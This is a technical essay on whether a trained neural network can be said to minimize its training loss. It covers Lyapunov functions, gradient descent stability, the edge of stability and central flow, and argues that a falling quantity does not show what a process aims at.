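# Training Loss as a Lyapunov Function and the Objectives of the Trained Network

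## Training a network and running it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a program runs the network on a collection of examples, scores the outputs with a single number called the training loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the loss tends to fall. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and people use the network to label photographs, write text or steer a robot. Researchers in AI alignment, who study whether AI systems do what their designers intend, want to know whether the trained network has an objective of its own, and the training loss is the obvious first candidate.

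People often summarize this by saying that "the network minimizes its loss". This can mean that the loss goes down while training changes the parameters, which is a claim about a training program and is usually roughly true. It can also mean that the finished network behaves in a way that makes the loss go down while it operates. That is a claim about how a network with fixed parameters behaves, and as the definitions below show, it is not well formed until someone specifies which quantity is supposed to go down.

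Loose wording about what minimizes the loss is common. MathWorks' *Custom Training Loop Model Loss Functions*, a page of software documentation, says that the learnable parameters "minimize the error" between predictions and targets. This wording is harmless in a manual but more misleading in a discussion of a trained network's objectives. For example, a comment under TurnTrout's *Four usages of loss in AI* suggests "GPT-3 reliably minimizes prediction error" as a possible description of that language model, but it is unclear whether the minimizing happened during training or happens every time the model generates text.

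### What changes and what stays fixed

*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2025) treats a network as a function Φ(θ, x) of its parameters θ and input x. It uses "dynamics *on* the network" for what happens when x is fed in with θ fixed, and "dynamics *of* the network" for how θ changes during training.

For training they need a loss. Take N training examples, each an input xᵢ with a correct answer yᵢ, and a function ℓ that measures the mismatch between an output and the correct answer and equals zero only when the two agree. The training loss is the average mismatch:

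L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(Φ(θ, xᵢ), yᵢ)

The examples sit inside this formula as constants. Once the training set exists, L depends on θ and on nothing else. Gradient descent, the basic training method, then repeats one step:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases, and the learning rate η sets the step size. In practice, most training programs estimate the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. The resulting sequence of parameter settings is the training trajectory.

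A network with one parameter can illustrate both training and running. Let the output be θx, let the training set hold the single example x = 1, y = 3, and let the loss be ½(θ − 3)². With θ starting at 0 and a learning rate of η = 0.5, three gradient descent steps take θ to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, and the loss falls from 4.5 to 1.125, then to about 0.28 and about 0.07. When the trained network is run, the input 2 gives 5.25 and the input 10 gives 26.25. The loss stays at about 0.07 however many inputs the network processes, because running it leaves θ at 2.625.

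Training includes running the network, since the program has to compute outputs before it can score them. But θ does not change during each of those computations, and the scoring comes afterwards and needs the correct answer y. In ordinary use there is usually no y to compare the output with.

### Three networks at work

A network's run-time trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through with its parameters fixed. What counts as a state depends on the network and its surroundings.

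| Process | What changes | What stays fixed | One tick of the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | the parameters θ | the training set, the loss formula | one parameter update |
| A classifier labels a photograph | the activations | θ, the photograph | one layer |
| A language model writes | the text so far | θ | one token |
| An agent acts | its surroundings and its memory | θ | one action |

An image classifier is the simplest case. The photograph enters as a list of numbers, each layer turns the list it receives into a new one (the activations), and the last layer yields a label. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) study language models as dynamical systems and call the path of a hidden state from layer to layer within a single pass a "vertical" trajectory. The term also fits a classifier. They point out that every layer has its own weights, so the rule for updating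 the state changes from layer to layer. The trajectory is also very short. Some quantity could fall between the first layer and the last, but the pass then ends, and the classifier has no surroundings to steer because its label doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. The state is the token sequence so far, up to the maximum length the model can take in. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and one of them is added to the sequence. Once the sequence reaches the maximum length, the oldest token is dropped each time a new one is added. Other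 descriptions of the same process choose a different state. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) uses the stored intermediate results (key-value pairs) that the model accumulates from earlier tokens, and Jaca and colleagues follow the hidden state of the newest token in what they call a "horizontal" trajectory. The parameters stay fixed in all of these descriptions.

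Zekri and colleagues also trained a toy GPT-like network, small enough to write out in full, on a string of 40 zeros and ones. Its window holds three digits, so it has only 14 possible states. As it generates text, such a chain settles into a stationary distribution, in which it visits each state with a fixed long-run frequency. How fast it settles depends on the temperature, a setting that users apply after training and that makes the choice of token more or less random. The toy model needed about 300 steps at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2, but at 0.2 it had not settled after a million. The gap between the current distribution over texts and the stationary one therefore does fall at run time, but it fell at very different speeds under the same θ.

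The third case is an agent, a network whose outputs are actions and whose next input depends on what those actions did. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Training raises the expected reward, so L(θ) can be defined as the negative expected reward, a single number for each parameter setting, averaged over many mazes. Within a single maze, the agent's position, its view and its distance to the nearest door all change. This distance is a different quantity from L, but it may well shrink with every step, so it is a good candidate for something the agent reduces while it runs.

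Hubinger and colleagues point out that after training, the agent's actions no longer depend causally on the criterion used to select it. If someone deleted the reward code, the agent would still take the same path. They also note that training selected this θ because it scored well, so the agent will score well in mazes like the ones it trained on.

### Lyapunov functions

Control theorists describe a quantity that keeps falling as a system moves with a Lyapunov function, a tool that goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 thesis. In the loose sense, a Lyapunov function is a function V of a system's state that is bounded below and never increases along the system's trajectories. Because of the lower bound, V must approach a limit. In the strict sense, V must also have its minimum at an equilibrium (a state in which the system stays put) and must decrease everywhere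 else nearby.

Textbook definitions often fall between the two. In the control lectures from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010), a Lyapunov function V must be non-negative, zero only at the equilibrium, and non-increasing along trajectories. Tedrake (2024) explains in *Underactuated Robotics* that if V has its minimum at the equilibrium and never increases, a system that starts close to the equilibrium stays close, and that if V strictly decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium, the system also converges to it.

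His first example is a pendulum with friction. Its state is the angle φ from the downward vertical together with the angular velocity ω. With mass m, rod length l, gravity g and friction coefficient b, the energy is

E = ½ml²ω² − mgl cos φ

and the equation of motion gives

dE/dt = −bω²

The right-hand side is never positive, so the energy never increases. Its lower bound is −mgl, which the pendulum reaches when it hangs at rest. E is therefore a Lyapunov function in the loose sense. It isn't one in the strict sense, because at the top of each swing ω is zero for an instant and the energy holds steady, although the pendulum isn't at a rest position. Tedrake handles this with LaSalle's principle, by which, under mild conditions, the system converges to the states in which it could *remain* with V constant. The pendulum can't remain at the top of a swing, so only the rest positions qualify.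 One of them is the pendulum balanced exactly upright, where the energy stays at +mgl.

The constants m, l, g and b affect how the pendulum swings but stay fixed during the swing, just as θ stays fixed while a network runs. Suppose a workshop builds a series of pendulums, adjusting b each time so that the next one settles sooner. Settling time, a function of b, falls from one pendulum to the next, while energy, a function of φ and ω, falls within each swing. Nobody would say that a swinging pendulum is reducing its settling time. Yet many people accept the equivalent claim that a running network is reducing its training loss, perhaps because "the network" can mean both the series of networks produced during training and the final trained one.

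### Why the loss cannot fall at run time

A Lyapunov function is defined on one state space. For training, that space is the set of possible parameter settings, and *On the ISS Property of the Gradient Flow* (2023) calls the loss a "natural choice for a candidate Lyapunov function" there. In *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026) use the loss, with an added penalty on large weights, as the Lyapunov function in a convergence proof. Both papers study simplified networks, and both use the loss this way for gradient flow, the idealization of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Nguegnang and colleagues' theorem is about stochastic gradient descent, which takes separate steps on random batches of examples. They show that its path comes to track the flow as the steps shrink. With steps of ordinary size, the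 loss can go up as well as down.

A running network's state space is a set of activations, texts or situations, and L does not take any of these as its argument. With θ fixed, L(θ) is a constant. It is a Lyapunov function of the running network only in the loose sense that it never increases, which is true of any constant.

One can also measure a network's error while it runs, but this error is a different function from the training loss L(θ). For example, one can give a language model a page someone else wrote and score its prediction of each word given the words before it. This error depends on the text so far, and it may well fall as the page goes on. Zekri and colleagues describe in-context learning, the ability of language models to adapt their predictions to examples in the prompt without any change to the parameters. Because the parameters stay fixed, so does L(θ), which is an average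 over the training set. The claim that a model "minimizes prediction error" as it reads is therefore about the error on each word, and it needs some evidence that this error falls.

Both kinds of function can appear in one design. *LyaNet* (2022) is a method for training networks whose hidden state evolves in continuous time. For each correct answer y, it defines a function V_y on the hidden state, and its training loss L penalizes the network when V_y falls too slowly as the network runs. If training brings L to exactly zero, V_y is guaranteed to fall exponentially on every training example, but the guarantee doesn't extend to other inputs or to a nonzero loss. Lowering L over parameters leads to a decrease in V_y over hidden states here only because the designers wrote V_y into L.

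(A warning about names. The *Lyapunov exponents* that Jaca and colleagues use measure how fast two nearly identical trajectories drift apart. A paper that reports a positive exponent for a language model has found sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. It has not found a falling quantity.)

### Systems that keep learning in use

So far θ has either moved or held still. Some systems go on updating their parameters while they work, and then both happen at once. Chemnitz and colleagues call a network in which each process influences the other an adaptive dynamical network. Its full state is a pair, the parameters and the run-time state, and a simple version moves like this:

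xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, θₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℓₜ(θₜ)

F stands for the running network together with whatever it acts on, and ℓₜ scores the parameters on whatever the system has just met.

L(θₜ) can now fall during use, which was impossible in the previous case. Whether it does fall and whether the system reduces some quantity in its surroundings are separate questions that need different measurements. Scoring θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on against a fixed set of examples shows whether the loss falls. The set must be fixed because ℓₜ changes with the system's experience, and a drop in it may only mean that the examples got easier. Tracking xₜ shows whether the system reduces a quantity in its surroundings. For example, a delivery robot could slide down an icy hill, away from its depot, while it trains its own forecast of how its wheels slip. Its forecast error would shrink while its distance to the depot grew. On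 a dry road, a bad update could increase the forecast error while the robot got closer to the depot. Finding one combined function of θ and x that falls doesn't answer either question, since either part of it can rise while the other drops faster.

In-context learning is part of running a network, not training it, although it resembles learning on the job. What the model learns from a prompt is held in the text and the activations, which are run-time state, and is lost when the text is removed.

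Many systems that learn in use alternate between running with fixed parameters and updating them. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which an agent crosses a small grid five times, and training may alter it only after the first and second crossings. The parameters θ are constant within each crossing. They remark that one can describe such a history as a sequence of successor agents connected by parameter updates. The same description applies to a system that updates at every tick. Such a system has definite parameters θₜ at any moment, and whether the next update would lower the loss does not determine what a network with those parameters would do if the updates stopped there.

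## When gradient descent lowers the training loss, and when it does not

With infinitely small steps, gradient descent lowers the training loss, because each step goes opposite to the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In actual training, the loss can go up for any of three reasons: training programs take finite steps, usually compute them from a fraction of the data, and often follow an update rule other than plain gradient descent.

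### Infinitely small steps

Gradient flow moves the parameters according to dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). By the chain rule, the loss then changes at the rate

dL/dt = ∇L(θ) · dθ/dt = −‖∇L(θ)‖²

Under gradient flow, dL/dt = −‖∇L‖², so the loss never rises and is constant only where the gradient is zero. This holds for any differentiable L. For the one-parameter network with loss ½(θ − 3)², the squared gradient equals 2L, so dL/dt = −2L and the loss decays as e^(−2t) from any starting point.

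Training losses usually have a lower bound of zero, which makes L a Lyapunov function of gradient flow in the loose sense. Often it isn't one in the strict sense. Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, with output abx, and must fit the single example x = 1, y = 1. Its loss ½(ab − 1)² is zero along the whole curve ab = 1. Every point on that curve is an equilibrium, but none is an isolated minimum, because neighboring points on the curve have the same loss. If the parameters are moved from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1), gradient flow returns them to a different point on the curve, because it conserves a² − b². Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, notes that connected sets of minima like this are typical in deep learning, where networks have more parameters than they need.

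LaSalle's principle covers this case. If a gradient-flow trajectory stays in a bounded region, it approaches the set of points where the gradient is zero, even if these points are not isolated. The principle doesn't guarantee a low loss there. In the example, the gradient is also zero at a = b = 0, where the loss is ½, and any trajectory that starts with a = −b converges to that point. Like the pendulum's upright position, the point is unstable, and almost any disturbance sends the parameters away from it.

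Some losses have no minimum. Classifiers commonly train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. This loss gets closer to zero as that probability rises, but never reaches zero. In the simplest case, L(θ) = log(1 + e^(−θ)), gradient flow increases θ forever. After a long time t, θ is roughly log t and the loss is roughly 1/t. The loss converges but θ does not, and LaSalle's principle does not apply because the trajectory is unbounded.

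### Steps of ordinary size

For a finite step, curvature matters. Let β be an upper limit on the curvature of L in any direction. If the slope stayed constant, a step of −η∇L would lower the loss by η‖∇L‖². The slope can flatten or reverse along the way, which costs at most ½βη²‖∇L‖². Putting the two together gives

L(θ − η∇L) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L‖²

*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) states this bound as the descent lemma, on which classical convergence proofs rely. If η is below 2/β and the gradient isn't zero, the loss must fall. Above 2/β, the bound allows the loss to rise but doesn't imply that it will.

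The loss L(w) = 5w² has curvature 10 everywhere, so its step-size threshold is 0.2. Its gradient is 10w, which the program follows exactly in each of the three cases below. With a step size of 0.15, w becomes w − 1.5w = −0.5w, and the loss drops to a quarter of its value. With a step size of 0.25, w becomes −1.5w, and the loss grows by a factor of 2.25 at every step, without limit. At exactly 0.2, w only changes sign at each step, so the loss stays the same.

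The bound uses the worst curvature anywhere. Litman gives an exact formula for a single step, from θ to θ′:

L(θ′) − L(θ) = −(‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2η)(2 − ηr)

Here r is the average curvature along the segment from θ to θ′, measured in the direction of the step, with more weight near θ. For any loss with continuous second derivatives, the loss falls if r is below 2/η and rises if r is above it. The claim that the loss falls "by construction" therefore depends on the curvature between θ and θ′, and the gradient at θ gives no information about that curvature.

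*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) works out a case in which the curvature varies. The loss ¼(x² − 1)² has minima at x = 1 and x = −1, both with curvature 2, and a local maximum between them at x = 0. The local threshold 2/η equals the curvature at the minima when the step size η is 1.

| Step size | Where x goes | What the loss does |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.828 | to a minimum | never rises |
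| 0.828 to 1 | to a minimum | can rise on the way |
| 1 to 1.236 | back and forth between two points | alternates between two values |
| 1.236 to about 1.302 | around cycles of 4, 8, 16 and more points | repeats with the cycle |
| about 1.302 to 2 | chaotic, with some periodic stretches of step sizes | mostly irregular |
| above 2 | typically off to infinity | grows without limit |

With a step size of 0.9 and a start at x = 1.27, the loss rises from 0.094 to 0.114 and then falls to 0.0065. The run converges even though L is not a Lyapunov function for it. A system can have many Lyapunov functions, and some other function of x falls at every step here. With a step size of 1.1, x ends up alternating between about 0.81 and 1.12, and the loss between about 0.028 and 0.015, for as long as training continues.

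The first two rows apply only to starting points that aren't too far from zero, and they exclude the rare ones from which gradient descent lands exactly on the local maximum at x = 0. The distance matters because the curvature of this loss, 3x² − 1, has no upper limit, so no single β bounds it everywhere. Even with a step size of 0.5, gradient descent starting at x = 3 moves to −9 and then to 351.

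### Minibatches, momentum, opponents and moving data

So far every step has used the exact gradient of the full loss. A step computed from a random batch, or minibatch, can raise that loss, even from its minimum. Suppose the one-parameter network has two training examples, both with input 1, and the correct answers are 2 and 4. With half the squared error as the mismatch, the full loss has its minimum at θ = 3, where it equals 0.5. A batch with only the first example has a gradient of 1 there, so a step with η = 0.5 takes θ to 2.5 and raises the full loss to 0.625. A batch with only the second example takes θ to 3.5, where the full loss is also 0.625.

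If training goes on like this, θ keeps jittering around 3 and the full loss averages about 0.67. A learning rate of 0.1 lowers the average to about 0.53, which is one reason people reduce the learning rate late in training. The jitter would stop if some θ fitted every example exactly, because every batch gradient would then be zero there.

Momentum creates a different problem. A program that uses it keeps a velocity v, built up from past gradients, and moves the parameters along v. In continuous time, with friction γ > 0,

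dθ/dt = v

dv/dt = −γv − ∇L(θ)

If the parameters reach the minimum with some velocity left, they coast past it and the loss rises. The quantity that never rises is L + ½‖v‖²:

d/dt (L + ½‖v‖²) = ∇L · v − γ‖v‖² − v · ∇L = −γ‖v‖²

This has the same form as the pendulum's energy, with the training loss as the potential energy. The state is now the pair (θ, v), but L depends only on θ. As with plain gradient descent, the calculation assumes infinitely small steps.

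Some methods train two networks against each other. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network produces images and the other learns to tell them from real ones. A minimal version has two players and the function f = xy. One player adjusts x to lower f while the other adjusts y to raise it, so dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x. Then

d/dt (x² + y²) = −2xy + 2xy = 0

The pair (x, y) circles the origin at a constant distance, and f swings between positive and negative values forever. With finite simultaneous steps, x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² each time, so the pair spirals outward. Each player follows the gradient of its own loss exactly, but that loss also depends on what the other player does, and no single function exists that both descend.

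In reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards for its actions, the data change during training. If L is the negative expected reward in a fixed environment, L is still a fixed function of θ, but the training program usually can't compute it. Instead, the program collects actions from the current policy (the network's rule for choosing actions) and uses them to lower a surrogate loss whose gradient matches that of L on average.

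Suppose a policy picks action A with probability p and action B otherwise, with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B. A common surrogate multiplies each reward by the negative logarithm of the chosen action's probability, which averages −p log p over a large batch. As training raises p from 0.1 to 0.37, the expected reward rises from 0.1 to 0.37, so L falls. But the surrogate, recomputed on each new policy's actions, climbs from 0.23 to 0.37. A small gradient step lowers the surrogate on the current batch, but the next batch comes from a different policy. Someone who watched only the surrogate over this range would think training was going badly. Methods that learn to predict future reward also have moving targets, because the targets are often computed partly from the network's own predictions.

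### The edge of stability

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with step size η makes the loss explode if the largest curvature, called the sharpness, exceeds 2/η. Neural networks can train successfully without staying below this threshold. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and co-workers reported that when plain gradient descent is run on the full training set, the sharpness typically climbs to 2/η and then hovers there, while the loss goes up and down in the short run and falls in the long run. They named this regime the edge of stability.

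In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) follow one such run in detail. They trained a Vision Transformer, a type of image network, on part of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They used the full training set for every step and a step size of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200.

The sharpness rose early in training and reached 200 around step 2900. The parameters then began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature, and the oscillations grew until the loss went up. At that point the sharpness dropped below 200, the oscillations shrank, and the sharpness started to rise again. This cycle repeated until around step 3600, when the curvature along a second direction also reached 200 and the parameters began to oscillate along both.

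A quadratic approximation of the loss explains why the swings grow but not why the sharpness drops. Alex Damian and co-workers found the explanation in 2023 by including the next term of the expansion. Let θ̄ be the point around which the parameters bounce, u the unit vector along the sharpest direction, x the current displacement along u, and S the sharpness. Then

∇L(θ̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xS u + ½x²∇S(θ̄)

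The middle term produces the bounce. It changes sign whenever x does, so it cancels over a full swing. The last term doesn't cancel, because it contains x², which is positive whatever the sign of x. Each gradient step on the loss therefore includes a step of size ½ηx² toward lower sharpness, even though the update rule has no explicit sharpness term. Larger swings strengthen this effect until the sharpness falls below the threshold and the swings shrink. Cohen and colleagues say that the earlier rise in sharpness, which they call progressive sharpening, still has no theoretical explanation.

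The two-parameter loss ½(ab − 1)² illustrates the effect of the oscillation. At a minimum, its sharpness is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, so gradient descent can settle at the first minimum but can settle at the second only by landing on it exactly. Gradient flow conserves a² − b², so it would stay near whichever minimum it started near. Each gradient descent step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so moderate oscillations gradually bring the two parameters closer in magnitude. Hofmann shows that this kind of balancing moves the parameters toward flatter minima.

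For losses of the form l(ab), *Product-Stability* (2026) proves that gradient descent converges even when it starts near a minimum slightly too sharp for the step size. The proof depends on this form, so it doesn't extend to networks in general.

Litman approaches the edge from the other direction and asks what would bring the curvature to 2/η in the first place. Write dₖ for the k-th step and rₖ for the average curvature along it. Adding up his one-step formula over K steps gives

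Σₖ ‖dₖ‖² (2/η − rₖ) = 2(L(θ₀) − L(θ_K))

If the loss can't go below zero, the right-hand side is at most twice the initial loss. If the parameters keep moving enough that the sum of ‖dₖ‖² grows without limit, while the loss stays bounded, the average of rₖ weighted by ‖dₖ‖² must approach 2/η. Litman proves this for full-batch gradient descent on any loss that is bounded below and has continuous second derivatives.

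Litman's theorem doesn't require the loss to fall at each step, but it gives the average curvature only for runs in which the parameters keep moving. The one-parameter network trained with η = 0.5 doesn't meet this condition. Its threshold is 4, its curvature is always 1, and its squared steps add up to only 3. The identity holds, since 3 × (4 − 1) = 9 is twice the initial loss of 4.5, but training converges with the curvature well below the threshold.

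### The central flow

Cohen and colleagues looked for order in the oscillating runs by averaging over the bounces. The middle term of the expansion drops out, and the averaged parameters follow

dθ̄/dt = −η[∇L(θ̄) + ½σ²∇S(θ̄)]

where σ² is the average of x². (They fold the step size into the equation, so that one unit of time corresponds to one step.) To find σ², they use the observation that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η. When gradient flow would push it higher, only one value of σ² holds it in place:

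σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L) / ‖∇S‖²

Substituting this value removes the part of ∇L that points along ∇S. Writing P∇L for what is left, the equation becomes dθ̄/dt = −ηP∇L, and the chain rule gives

dL/dt = −η ∇L · P∇L = −η‖P∇L‖² ≤ 0

They call the resulting path the central flow. Below the threshold, it is ordinary gradient flow, and a more general version handles several oscillating directions at once. Along this path, the loss never rises, and it never falls faster than it would under gradient flow at the same point, where its rate of change is −η‖∇L‖², because the limit on sharpness removes part of the gradient.

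The training loss is therefore a Lyapunov function for the central flow, a smoothed version of the path that the training program follows. The loss at the actual parameters is higher, by about σ²/η on average when one direction oscillates. Cohen and colleagues picture a valley, with the central flow running near the floor and the actual parameters bouncing between the walls.

The training loss provably decreases monotonically along the central flow, but there is no proof that gradient descent stays close to this flow. Cohen and colleagues derive that claim by informal averaging and support it with experiments on six kinds of network, using image data and a synthetic sorting task. In the Vision Transformer run, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow.

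The evidence for the central flow is good for small networks trained on the full data set, but computing the flow for large networks takes too much computation. The flow matches gradient descent less well at large step sizes, and often for cross-entropy loss and for networks whose activation functions have abrupt kinks. At very large step sizes, gradient descent sometimes diverged in the middle of training, while the central flow never did. A falling loss along the flow therefore does not guarantee that the actual run will succeed.

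### Derivations and rivals from 2026

In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) replaces the informal averaging with a limit. He splits the loss into a steep valley g and a gentle tilt εh along its floor, then lets ε shrink. The dynamics separate into three timescales: the parameters bounce at every step, the bounces grow and shrink over roughly 1/√ε steps, and the parameters drift along the valley over roughly 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.0001, these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. On the slowest timescale, the limit is the central flow.

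Berthier describes his results as "conjectures with strong supporting evidence" rather than theorems. His method matches terms of the same size without bounding the terms it leaves out. He also has to assume that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and he notes that one can construct artificial examples in which this assumption fails and the central flow gives the wrong prediction. His result helps explain the central flow but gives no guarantee for a particular network.

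Regis and Chewi's rod flow keeps some of the motion that the central flow averages away. It treats two consecutive parameter settings as the ends of a rod and follows the rod's midpoint and length. The underlying step-by-step equations are exact, but converting them to continuous time introduces approximation. For a quadratic loss, they prove that a rod centered on the minimum shrinks when the sharpness is below 2/η and grows when it is above. For the loss ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴, with S above 2/η, they show that the rod can settle at a stable length whose squared half is S/Q − 2/(ηQ). These proofs establish the threshold and the self-stabilization for toy losses, while the evidence for actual networks is experimental.

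Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, objects that rod flow misses the self-stabilization when training first reaches the edge. His own model has three equations, for the center of the oscillation, its direction and its half-length x. The last of these is

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

In Marion's model, the sharpness settles near 2/η because of how the equations interact, whereas Cohen and colleagues impose this as a condition. The model reproduced the loss spikes of a Vision Transformer trained with a step size of 0.02. Marion calls the derivation intuitive and doesn't claim that it applies everywhere. For instance, it fails for quadratic losses, because their curvature is constant and so can't change to stop x from growing.

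Regis and Chewi returned to the problem in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026). They derive both flows from a function that Litman had introduced, the edge coupling, which takes two parameter settings:

A(θ, θ′) = L(θ) + L(θ′) − ‖θ − θ′‖²/2η

The stationary points of A are exactly the fixed points and two-point cycles of gradient descent. The revised rod flow, which corrects an error that affected the original at the onset of the edge, moves the midpoint to lower A and the half-difference between the settings to raise it. As in the game f = xy, one variable descends and the other ascends, so there is no general reason for A to fall along the flow.

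The unified derivation also explains why some models predict a smooth fall in the loss and others do not. Rod flow averages only over the individual bounces and keeps the slower build-up and decay of the swings. Marion's model also keeps the build-up and decay, so it can reproduce the spikes. The central flow, the coarsest of the three, averages over both the bounces and the build-up and decay. Its guarantee that the loss falls monotonically comes from averaging away the episodes in which the loss rises.

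The same paper derives both flows for methods with momentum, including Adam, a widely used method that also adjusts the step size for each parameter. Cohen and colleagues had already derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, but not for methods with momentum. Minibatch training remains a larger gap in the theory. Litman extends his curvature theorem to it, and Cohen and colleagues cite observations of similar dynamics there, but they don't know whether such training oscillates around a smooth, noise-free path. For a large model trained on minibatches, the main evidence that the loss is falling is still the measured loss curve.

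## Why a falling quantity does not show what a process aims at

If loss falls steadily throughout a training run, most people would say that the training aims at low loss. They reason the same way about markets, brains and evolving populations. In each case, they infer from the fall of some quantity Q along a process's trajectories that the process aims at low Q.

Saying that a process aims to reduce a quantity adds something to the observation that the quantity fell only if "aims" also covers cases that nobody has observed yet. Suppose a heater with its thermostat set to 20 degrees warms a cold room to 20, while a cup of hot coffee in another room, where the air is at 20 degrees, cools to 20. The gap to 20 shrinks in both cases. If someone then opens a window in each room on a freezing day, the heater runs longer and keeps its room near 20, while the coffee cools toward zero with the air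 around it. In a modest sense the heater aims at 20 degrees and the coffee doesn't, but nobody could have learned this from the shrinking gaps alone.

### Many quantities fall together

If Q falls, then so do 2Q, Q³, e^Q and every other increasing function of Q. These functions all put the states in the same order, so one could treat them as a single aim in different units. But a process can also lower functions that put the states in different orders. For example, the equations

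dx/dt = −x − y

dy/dt = x − y

describe a point that spirals into the origin. Along the spiral,

d/dt (x² + y²) = −2x² − 2y²

d/dt (x² + 2y²) = −2x² + 2xy − 4y²

and both rates are negative everywhere except at the origin. Compare the points (1.2, 0) and (0, 1). The function x² + y² is lower at (0, 1), with 1 against 1.44, while x² + 2y² is lower at (1.2, 0), with 1.44 against 2. Someone who says that the point aims at a low value of one of them has to explain why it isn't the other, and the trajectories give no help.

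Mangesius and Delvenne (2014), in *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems*, describe a family of such functions. In a consensus system, each node of a network has a value xᵢ that moves toward the values of its neighbors until all of them agree. One example is a set of identical capacitors joined by resistors, whose voltages even out over time. As they do, the stored electric energy falls, and so does the sum of H(xᵢ) over the nodes for any strictly convex function H (one whose graph curves upward everywhere), such as the fourth power or the exponential. Mangesius and Delvenne prove that strict convexity is also necessary for such a sum to be a strict Lyapunov function.

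Steepest descent doesn't single out the energy either, because its direction depends on how one measures the length of a step, a choice mathematicians call a metric. Mangesius and Delvenne show that when the connections are symmetric, the voltages' motion is steepest descent on every function in the family, each with its own metric.

### Every stable system has one

Under Lyapunov's theorem, which *Metriplectic relaxation to equilibria* (2025) restates, trajectories near an equilibrium converge to it if it has a strict Lyapunov function. In 1949 the mathematician José Luis Massera proved a converse theorem for asymptotically stable equilibria, which are those that nearby trajectories stay close to and converge to. He showed that every such equilibrium has a strict Lyapunov function, given mild smoothness conditions.

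The idea of the construction is simple. Put the equilibrium at zero, start the system at x, follow it forever, and add up its squared distance from zero along the way:

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖² dt

V is the integral of the squared distance from zero over the rest of the trajectory. As the system moves, less of the trajectory remains, so V falls at the rate ‖x‖². For the coffee, with x as its temperature above the room's and dx/dt = −x, the integral is ½x². If a system approaches zero too slowly for the integral to be finite, we can replace the squared distance with a function that shrinks faster near zero, and Massera's lemma guarantees that a suitable one exists. The construction uses only the system's trajectories. It works equally well for coffee, a heater, or a chess program that always ends up in the same position, so the existence of V can't be evidence about what produced the trajectories.

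Charles Conley extended the idea to systems without a stable equilibrium. He proved that any flow on a compact space (roughly, a bounded one that includes its edges) has a continuous function that never rises along any trajectory. The function stays constant only at states to which the system returns, or could return with arbitrarily small nudges, and it falls everywhere else. A clock hand returns to every position it passes, so the only such function for a clock is a constant.

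Some of these quantities have names that suggest a purpose. One is surprise, the negative logarithm of a state's long-run probability. Friston and Ao (2012) use it in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* to explain what adaptive agents optimize. They consider systems with random disturbances and stable long-run statistics, and split the average motion into a part that leads toward more probable states and a part that circulates among equally probable ones. The first part can only lower surprise and the second leaves it unchanged, so they conclude that every policy, meaning the system's expected motion, reduces surprise.

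This result holds for living things, but also for a mass sliding with friction in a potential, a case Friston and Ao derive from the same formula. Because the long-run probabilities come from the system's own behavior, a state has low surprise if the system often visits it. An animal that regularly walked into fires and survived would have low surprise in a fire. Friston and Ao also point out that one can derive a cost function from any flow, but that a cost function is not enough to specify a flow because it leaves out the circulating part.

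### One quantity, many processes

Even when everyone agrees on Q, different processes can lower it. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, criticize neuroscientists who assume that the brain minimizes some cost function and then use gradient descent to predict the brain's dynamics. The prediction also depends on the metric, which the cost function does not determine.

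Their simplest example has the cost (x − 1)², with x starting at 2. Gradient flow gives x = 1 + e^(−2t). If we use √x as the variable instead, gradient flow on the same cost gives x = 1/(1 − ½e^(−8t)). At t = 0.25, x is about 1.61 in the first case and 1.07 in the second. With more than one variable, the route can change as well as the speed. Surace and colleagues compare this with a hiker who always walks at right angles to the contour lines on a map, and who takes a different route if given a map with skewed axes.

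The choice of metric has mattered in practice. Researchers derived a 2007 rule for how a neuron adjusts its own response from a cost function and the ordinary Euclidean metric. In 2013 other researchers derived different dynamics from the same cost function with a metric based on probability distributions. For a model of synapses, Surace and colleagues find that the experimental data fit the Euclidean metric but are probably too few to exclude one based on energy use.

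### Rewriting any improvement as gradient descent

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) prove in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* that this freedom in the metric is enough to make almost any successful learning rule look like gradient descent.

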